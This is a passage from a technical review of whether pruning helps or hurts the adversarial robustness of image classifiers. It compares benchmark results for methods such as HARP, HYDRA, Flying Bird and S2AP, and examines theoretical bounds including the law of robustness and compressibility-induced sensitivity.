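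Schmolli and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on these networks, but PGD is probably adequate at such small perturbation budgets. On a 90% sparse VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, the stronger versions of PGD used in AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points at 2/255 and 1.6 at 4/255. The small budgets are a bigger limitation, because robust overfitting is usually mild there and a curve measured at 8/255 could look different.

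### Retesting published methods with AutoAttack

Pruning methods are hard to compare across papers because the dense networks, training recipes and attacks differ. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 methods for producing sparse robust networks and found that only nine had any AutoAttack results. They retrained the 11 methods whose public code they could run and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255.

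The benchmark includes HARP and RADMM. HARP extends HYDRA by also learning how many weights each layer should keep. RADMM uses constrained optimisation to shrink less useful weights, then removes the smallest. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10. Robust Bird and Flying Bird have no entry for a dense network because they don't prune a trained dense network.

| Method | ResNet-18: dense | 90% | 95% | 99% | VGG-16: dense | 90% | 95% | 99% |
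|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 | 45.09 | 42.83 | 41.21 | 42.02 |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 | 42.78 | 43.81 | 42.61 | 35.56 |
| RADMM | 44.42 | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 | 41.59 | 39.92 | 38.44 | 31.30 |
| Robust Bird | – | 43.35 | 44.60 | 37.08 | – | 41.62 | 41.80 | 37.46 |
| Flying Bird | – | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 | – | 43.95 | 44.47 | 40.49 |

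HARP scores high partly because it starts from a better dense network. In ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, HARP loses 4.1 points, HYDRA 3.6 and RADMM 0.7, each compared with its own dense network. HARP's advantage is clearer at 99% sparsity, where it loses 4.0 points and HYDRA loses 8.1.

Flying Bird never trains a dense network, but it has the highest scores at 90% and 95% sparsity for both architectures. Pruning after training therefore has no clear advantage over keeping the network sparse throughout training, except perhaps at 99% sparsity.

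Piras and colleagues attribute the success of HARP and Flying Bird to how they divide weights among the layers. When they combined magnitude pruning with LAMP, a rule for setting each layer's sparsity that takes little compute, ResNet-18's robust accuracy rose from 39.69% to 42.19% at 90% sparsity and from 30.04% to 36.98% at 99%. Chen and colleagues' results also support this explanation.

The benchmark also compares its results with the PGD figures in the original papers and concludes that several papers overestimated robustness. For Flying Bird's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, the original figure was 50.97%, and the benchmark's is 46.49%. But Chen and colleagues' dense ResNet-18 also scored 3.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so most of the 4.5-point difference is not due to pruning.

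A difference of a point or two between methods is weak evidence that one is better. On SVHN, Flying Bird's ResNet-18 scored 39.81% at 90% sparsity and 47.43% at 95%, which is hard to explain as an effect of removing more weights. The ranking also depends on the attack size. Among the three methods for which Piras and colleagues plotted accuracy against attack size, HARP was the most robust to small attacks, Flying Bird was usually the most robust around 8/255, and HYDRA was the most robust to larger attacks.

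### Making the choice of mask less sensitive

In the four-weight example, the scores 0.505 and 0.537 are so close that a slight change could swap the two weights. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to find scores for which such swaps do little harm. They apply the idea behind adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to the scores:

$$\min_s\max_z\hat L\big(\theta\odot M(s+z)\big),\qquad \|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|.$$

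Here L̂ is the loss on attacked images, and z is a change to the scores. In each layer l, the length of z is at most a small fraction γ of the length of the scores. Each update works as in AWP, with scores in place of weights. After choosing the mask, S2AP fine-tunes the remaining weights with AWP.

The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 pruned with HARP on CIFAR-10, before and after fine-tuning. The dense network scored 49.36%.

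| Sparsity | HARP, before | With S2AP, before | HARP, after | With S2AP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.88 | 49.55 | 48.86 | 50.10 |
| 90% | 49.42 | 49.60 | 49.47 | 50.34 |
| 95% | 49.04 | 48.43 | 48.29 | 49.50 |
| 99% | 40.99 | 41.86 | 42.24 | 42.98 |

S2AP's average gain is 0.3 points before fine-tuning and 1.0 afterwards, so most of the benefit here seems to come from using AWP in fine-tuning, not from the better mask. Fine-tuning HARP's ordinary mask with AWP would test this directly. The mask matters more in some other cases, such as VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, where S2AP raised HARP's accuracy before fine-tuning from 24.22% to 36.41%, but after fine-tuning the difference was only 0.7 points.

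During the mask search, perturbing the scores at least works better than perturbing the weights. At 90% sparsity, perturbing the weights gave 47.80% before fine-tuning, worse than HARP without perturbation.

At 80% to 95% sparsity, the fine-tuned S2AP networks are slightly more robust than the dense one. This isn't good evidence that pruning improves robustness, because the dense network had neither AWP nor the extra training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, AWP alone gave a dense network a larger gain.

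Piras and colleagues also report changes in the "robust generalisation gap", by which they mean standard accuracy minus robust accuracy. Their figures don't compare accuracy on training and test images, so a smaller gap in their tables doesn't indicate less overfitting.

S2AP applies the method to vision transformers, apparently for the first time. With HYDRA, a small transformer on CIFAR-10 had 26.45% accuracy at 20% sparsity and 24.71% at 50%. S2AP raised these to 27.85% and 25.86%. These accuracies are too low to be good evidence of how well a strong robust transformer would survive pruning.

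### Can a pruned network overfit during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is another round of adversarial training, so robust overfitting could occur there too. None of *HYDRA*, the benchmark and S2AP reports accuracy for both the best and the final checkpoint, nor do Schmolli and colleagues for their Tiny-ImageNet networks. Their results show how robust the finished networks are, but not whether the networks were more robust earlier in fine-tuning.

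The S2AP experiments do allow a related comparison, between a network just after pruning and the same network after fine-tuning. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on SVHN for HARP and HYDRA without S2AP.

| Network and method | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, HARP | 46.56 → 40.06 | 49.04 → 40.14 | 41.66 → 38.16 | 40.79 → 35.24 |
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 45.74 → 42.56 | 45.61 → 41.83 | 44.53 → 40.53 | 40.85 → 40.83 |
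| WideResNet-28-4, HARP | 43.79 → 36.73 | 45.89 → 34.70 | 41.69 → 31.66 | 43.58 → 30.09 |
| WideResNet-28-4, HYDRA | 49.43 → 42.95 | 43.80 → 36.29 | 48.01 → 43.99 | 40.57 → 31.24 |
| VGG-16, HARP | 46.95 → 47.28 | 47.30 → 49.16 | 46.51 → 49.16 | 43.42 → 46.33 |
| VGG-16, HYDRA | 45.78 → 46.13 | 44.22 → 48.04 | 42.43 → 45.95 | 31.06 → 41.52 |

Fine-tuning, which is meant to restore a pruned network's accuracy, lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 13 points in 15 of the 16 ResNet-18 and WideResNet results. *HYDRA* describes a smaller drop after fine-tuning in a WideResNet-28-4 on SVHN at 99% sparsity and suggests that the learning rate may have changed too abruptly between pruning and fine-tuning.

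Robust overfitting is a plausible explanation. In Rice and colleagues' SVHN runs, robust accuracy began to fall early, at a learning rate of 0.01, and HYDRA's fine-tuning starts at the same rate. If overfitting is the cause, even 90% or 95% sparsity didn't prevent it here.

The dense networks may have overfitted as well. The dense ResNet-18 scored 42.08% on SVHN, seven points less than HARP's 90% sparse version scored before fine-tuning. The 20 epochs of choosing a mask may have undone some of the damage from training the dense network.

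Other results are harder to explain as robust overfitting. VGG-16 became more robust during fine-tuning at every level of sparsity. AWP nearly eliminates the late drop in dense networks on CIFAR-10, but it didn't prevent the decline in ResNet-18. With S2AP at 80% sparsity, robust accuracy still fell from 49.18% to 41.50%. Fine-tuning may also have traded some robustness for standard accuracy, which Piras and colleagues report only for the finished networks. On CIFAR-10, the changes in ResNet-18 were much smaller, from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of about 1.3. Recording robust accuracy on both training and test images after every epoch of fine-tuning would show whether the decline is robust overfitting.

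### Can pruning replace adversarial training?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that pruning makes a network more robust even if it was never trained on adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues argued in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) that moderate sparsity makes ordinary networks harder to attack, but too much makes them easier. In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Jordao and Pedrini reported that removing whole structures, such as filters, improves robustness by acting as a regulariser.

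The evidence for this claim is weak. Piras and colleagues point out that Jordao and Pedrini tested their networks only with FGSM, a one-step attack that a network can resist through gradient masking alone. *One Less Reason for Filter Pruning* (2023), which has "free adversarial robustness" in its subtitle, also uses ordinary training. According to the benchmark's survey, its tests used FGSM and PGD with fewer than ten steps.

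The sparse networks in *Domain-Aware Pruning* also outperformed dense ones under PGD, but an ordinary dense network is easy to beat. HYDRA's ordinary VGG-16 classified 95.0% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but none of the images attacked at 8/255, while its adversarially trained counterpart classified 51.9% of the attacked images correctly. A sparse network with 5% robust accuracy would beat the ordinary VGG-16 and still be useless as a defence. A convincing test would use AutoAttack at 8/255 and include an adversarially trained network for comparison.

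Removing weights from an ordinary network can make it much more robust if adversarial examples are used to choose which weights to remove. *HYDRA* searched for a robust subnetwork in the same ordinary VGG-16 and found that removing half the weights, without changing the others, raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 43.5%.

The search lowers the loss on attacked images just as adversarial training does, so it doesn't replace it. It chooses which weights to keep instead of changing their values, and it can work even on a network with random weights. Piras and colleagues applied this method, known as robust scratch tickets, to a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity and reached 34.42% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The result is hard to reproduce, though, as the same method at the same sparsity reached only 14.31% in the earlier benchmark.

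## What does theory predict about sparsity and robustness?

Sparse networks have been more robust than dense ones in some experiments and less robust in others, and there are theoretical arguments for either result. Some concern the robust generalisation gap, which should shrink if a network has fewer weights to memorise with. Others concern sensitivity, or how much a small change to an image can change the network's output. Pruning can lower or raise sensitivity, depending on which weights are removed and how the remaining ones change.

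### A bound for compressible networks

A theorem supports the idea that sparse networks memorise less. Balda, Behboodi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* that a network generalises under attack if a much simpler network can approximate it. Chen and colleagues cite this work as part of their reason for trying sparsity.

The theorem uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. An image's margin under attack is the lowest margin that any permitted change can produce. Let f be the trained network and A a finite set of simpler networks. Suppose A contains a network g whose margins under attack differ from f's by at most γ on every training image. Then, with high probability,

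$$R(g)\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{m}}.$$

R(g) is g's robust error on new images, R̂_γ(f) is the share of the m training images on which f's margin under attack is γ or less, and |A| is the number of networks in A. A single network chosen in advance probably has about the same robust error on training images as on new ones, but the last term is needed because one of many candidates may do well on the training images by chance. Sparse networks take less information to describe, so there are fewer candidates.

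For realistic networks, the allowance for luck is far too large to be useful. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it is below 10 percentage points only if log|A| is below 500, so that about 720 bits are enough to specify any network in A. A ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity still has about 1.1 million weights. Even with a mask fixed in advance and only two possible values per weight, the allowance would be about 3.9, well above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

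Balda and colleagues don't require weights to be exactly zero. They measure the effective number of weights in a list as

$$\bar s=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sqrt{|w_i|}\right)^2}{\sum_i|w_i|}.$$

Four equal weights have an effective number of 4, while for weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 1.65. For a fully connected network, the bound depends on the effective number of weights entering each neuron and the effective number of neurons in each layer, but not explicitly on the number of inputs or classes. The bound assumes that inputs lie between −1 and 1, that layers are rescaled so the absolute weights entering any neuron add up to at most 1, and that the required margin γ is more than four times the perturbation budget ε. If γ is 1, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.2 makes the allowance about 3.6 times as large, and the allowance grows without limit as ε approaches 0.25. A larger γ avoids this,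 but fewer training images reach the margin.

The bound also applies to the compressed network g, not to the original f. Balda and colleagues tested the bound on a three-layer MNIST network, which they trained normally for the first half of the run and against PGD attacks for the second. The bound fell once adversarial training began, and the effective number of weights tended to fall too. This suggests that adversarial training concentrates the weights. The experiment doesn't show whether concentrating them improves generalisation, because it didn't compare sparse networks with dense ones.

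### Why a smaller gap may not mean better robustness

Robust test error is robust training error plus the gap between them, so a limit on the gap alone doesn't limit test error. Suppose a dense network has a training error of 10% and a gap of at most 40 points, while a sparse one has a training error of 35% and a gap of at most 20 points. The dense network's test error is at most 50%, but the sparse network's could be as high as 55%, even though the limit on its gap is half as large. This matters because most of the reduction in the gap in Chen and colleagues' experiments came from lower training accuracy.

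Limited capacity also does not by itself predict that robust accuracy will fall late in training. With a static mask, the network has as many weights at epoch 200 as at epoch 100. A bound based on that number allows the same gap between training and test error at both points, while the training error keeps falling. The bound on test error therefore improves while the actual robust accuracy gets worse. Capacity can explain why a large gap is possible, but the late drop must come from something that changes during training, such as the network starting to memorise hard images after the learning-rate cut. The effective number of weights could also change, but Balda and colleagues didn't study a run with robust overfitting.

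### Sparse linear classifiers

Sparsity might also make a classifier less sensitive to attack. Guo and colleagues begin their case for this with a linear classifier, which multiplies an image x by weights w, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_1}\ \text{ under }\ell_\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2}\ \text{ under }\ell_2,$$

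where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

A linear classifier with weights 1 and 0.25 gives an "image" with two inputs, 2 and 0.5, a score of 2.125. To bring the score to zero, an attacker has to change each input by 1.70 under ℓ∞, or move the image a distance of 2.06 under ℓ2. Removing the smaller weight lowers the score to 2, and both figures become 2.00. Pruning therefore makes this classifier slightly easier to attack under ℓ2 but harder under ℓ∞, because the smaller weight added little to the score while giving an ℓ∞ attacker another input to exploit.

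Pruning helps only if the removed input is weak. If both inputs are 2 and both weights are 1, pruning one weight leaves the ℓ∞ figure at 2.00 and lowers the ℓ2 figure from 2.83 to 2.00.

Guo and colleagues' theorem assumes two equally common classes and a classifier with the same accuracy t on both. Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, r_∞, then satisfies

$$r_\infty\le\frac t2\cdot\frac{w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\varepsilon\|w\|_1},$$

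where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average correctly classified images of the two classes. Since ‖w‖₁ is in the denominator, sparse weights can raise this limit. But a higher upper limit doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. If the average images in the first example are (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5) and ε is 0.5, the limit rises from 3.4t to 4t with pruning, although robust accuracy can't exceed t anyway. Pruning can also reduce t. In the earlier example with 3,072 very noisy inputs, a classifier that used only one of them would be right about 55% of the time.

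Linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s behaved much as the analysis suggests. Sparse classifiers tended to be more accurate under FGSM attacks, while the average ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary fell slightly after the first round of pruning, from 2.010 to 2.001.

Guo and colleagues prove that, for deep networks, an upper bound on the average Lipschitz constant near a given image falls as sparsity increases. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change to its input. The proof assumes that each weight is removed independently at random and that the others keep their values. Magnitude pruning breaks the first assumption, and retraining breaks the second.

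The guaranteed reduction is also tiny. In the published proof sketch, it comes from the chance that every neuron in the last hidden layer switches off, so that the output no longer depends on the image. If that layer has 100 neurons with 300 inputs each, half the inputs are already inactive, and pruning removes 90% of the weights, the proof's lower bound on the chance that a given neuron switches off is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about two in ten million. All 100 neurons would have to switch off at the same time.

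Their experiments with ordinary training are therefore more informative than the theorem about deep networks, including the harm from too much pruning. A small digit classifier with 99% of its weights removed had 67.9% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 78.9% for the dense version.

### Do sparse networks reach flatter minima?

Chen and colleagues argue that sparse networks generalise better because they reach flatter minima, where the training loss rises less when the weights change. As evidence, they plot the loss around ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. In these plots, the 90% sparse networks from Flying Bird and Flying Bird+ have wider minima than the dense network. They don't report a numerical measure of sharpness.

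This is weak evidence. Each plot covers only two directions among millions, so it can miss the sharpest ones. The comparison also uses final checkpoints, by which point the dense network has overfitted more. Since sharpness grows during robust overfitting, the sparse networks may look flatter because they overfitted less, rather than overfitting less because they are flatter. The plots also leave out the small dense network, which would show whether masks affect flatness beyond reducing the number of weights.

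Even a numerical comparison of flatness would face He and colleagues' objection that networks with different numbers of weights are hard to compare. A sparse network can look flat because fewer of its weights can change. The experiments on dense networks also showed that flatness predicts the robust generalization gap better than it predicts robust test accuracy.

### The law of robustness

The main theoretical argument against sparsity is that a network may need many spare weights to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show that fitting n noisy examples takes roughly n weights, but fitting them with a small Lipschitz constant takes roughly nd, where d is the number of inputs. The main assumptions are:

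- The network has p weights of limited size, and small changes to them cause only small changes to its output.
- The images come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function that changes slowly has nearly the same value on most images. High-dimensional normal distributions have this property.
- The labels contain noise with variance σ², which no classifier can predict from the images.
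- The network's mean squared error on the training set is below σ² by some amount a, so it has fitted part of the noise.

Under these assumptions, with high probability and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac a\sigma\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L. This function is nearly constant on most images, so it is unlikely to match random labels. The probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

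If only s of a network's p weights are nonzero, s replaces p in the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, apart from a logarithmic factor. This holds no matter which weights remain, so Flying Bird's search through many masks can gain at most that factor. Removing 90% of the weights multiplies the limit by about √10, or 3.2.

Whether this limit matters for CIFAR-10 depends on d. If d counts every colour value, nd is about 154 million, far more than the 11 million weights of a dense ResNet-18. But photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have colour values. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 effective dimensions for MNIST. If CIFAR-10 had 30, nd would be 1.5 million, between the dense network's 11 million weights and the 1.1 million left at 90% sparsity.

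"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its law with Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST networks, a comparison it describes as highly speculative. The law suggests that good robustness would take 1 to 10 million weights, and in the experiments it took about 0.2 to 3 million. An estimate based only on the number of training images would be tens of thousands of weights.

The result also depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and derives a lower bound of order √(n/p), so having weights in proportion to n may be enough. A ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity has about 22 weights per CIFAR-10 training image, so this bound gives little reason to expect harm from pruning.

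The law doesn't apply to a sparse network that doesn't fit the noise. Early stopping can also prevent a network from fitting the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite Rice and colleagues' results as support. The law is also consistent with the common explanation of sparse double descent, in which a network with barely enough weights fits wrong labels less smoothly. This is only a possible connection, because the law gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

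### Does fitting noise create a robust gap?

The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, not to robust test error, and Bubeck and Sellke left the link between them as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up with a short argument. Let R̂ be the mean squared error on unaltered training images, L the Lipschitz constant and ε an ℓ2 budget. An attack can move the output by at most Lε, so the robust training error is at most (√R̂ + Lε)². On new images, no predictor can have an average error below the noise σ². The gap between robust test and training error is therefore at least

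$$\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon\right)^2.$$

If σ² is 0.25, R̂ is 0.04 and Lε is 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.09 and the gap is at least 0.16. If further training lowers R̂ to 0.01 without changing Lε, the guaranteed gap grows to 0.21. But this is because the training error falls, so the formula still doesn't predict a rise in test error.

The result doesn't imply that sparse networks have larger gaps either, because it applies to all functions with Lipschitz constant L, however many weights they have. If pruning makes a network less smooth, as the law of robustness suggests, L increases and the guaranteed gap shrinks. In the first example, the formula no longer guarantees a gap once Lε reaches 0.3.

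More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. For the whole class of functions, the bound grows as n^(1/d), as in earlier work. With n = 50,000 images and d = 3,072 inputs, that is a factor of only 1.004. When they consider only functions with small error, the bound also depends on the perturbation budget.

### When compression creates sensitive directions

Two networks with the same sparsity can differ greatly in sensitivity. The table shows three ways to arrange the weights between four inputs and four neurons, each with squared weights that add up to 4. Sensitivity under ℓ∞ is the most that any neuron's weighted sum can change when each input moves by up to 1. Under ℓ2, it is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the ℓ2 length of a change to its inputs.

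| Weights in the layer | Sparsity | ℓ∞ sensitivity | ℓ2 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen weights of 0.5 | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| One weight of 1 per neuron, each from a different input | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| Four weights of 1, all in one neuron | 75% | 4 | 2 |

Scattering the remaining weights halves the sensitivity under both norms, while concentrating them in one neuron doubles it under ℓ∞. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of concentration, mainly neuron compressibility, where a few neurons hold most of a layer's weight, and spectral compressibility, where a few directions account for most of what the layer does. An attacker can change the input along these dominant directions, and the layer then magnifies the change.

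Their upper bound on a layer's ℓ∞ sensitivity rises when fewer neurons dominate, but falls when fewer weights dominate within each neuron. This fits Guo and colleagues' argument about ‖w‖₁. It also means the warning doesn't automatically apply to Robust Bird or Flying Bird, which remove individual weights and could leave the remaining ones well scattered.

The comparison assumes that the total size of the weights stays the same. Deleting neurons without changing the others can't increase a layer's sensitivity, but the remaining weights may grow during further training. Deleting individual weights can increase ℓ2 sensitivity even without retraining. For example, two neurons with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretch a change in the input by a factor of at most 1.41, and setting the −1 to zero raises this maximum to 1.62. Some robustness certificates instead use the sum of squared weights, which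 always falls when a weight is removed, so they can improve even if the layer has become more sensitive.

To test the mechanism, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and encouraged spectral compressibility while holding the total size of that layer's weights fixed. Robust accuracy fell sharply as compressibility increased. The attacks aligned more closely with the layer's dominant directions and caused larger changes in its output, as the theory predicts. Robust accuracy also fell as compressibility increased in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

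Compressibility also made networks more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which the same change fools the network on many images. Making the weights larger without concentrating them increased vulnerability to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones. This supports the claim that compression creates sensitive directions that many images share.

The pattern persisted under adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255. In Barsbey and colleagues' tests of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the network trained to be compressible never matched the accuracy of the unpruned ordinary network on clean or attacked images. But it held up much better than the ordinary network when they removed many filters from both. They reduced the damage from pruning by preventing a few filters from becoming much larger than the rest, and by choosing each layer's pruning level according to how much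 of its weight would be lost.

These experiments compare robustness between networks rather than over the course of training. Barsbey and colleagues used early stopping by default, so their results don't show whether concentrating the weights makes the drop in robustness late in training larger or smaller.
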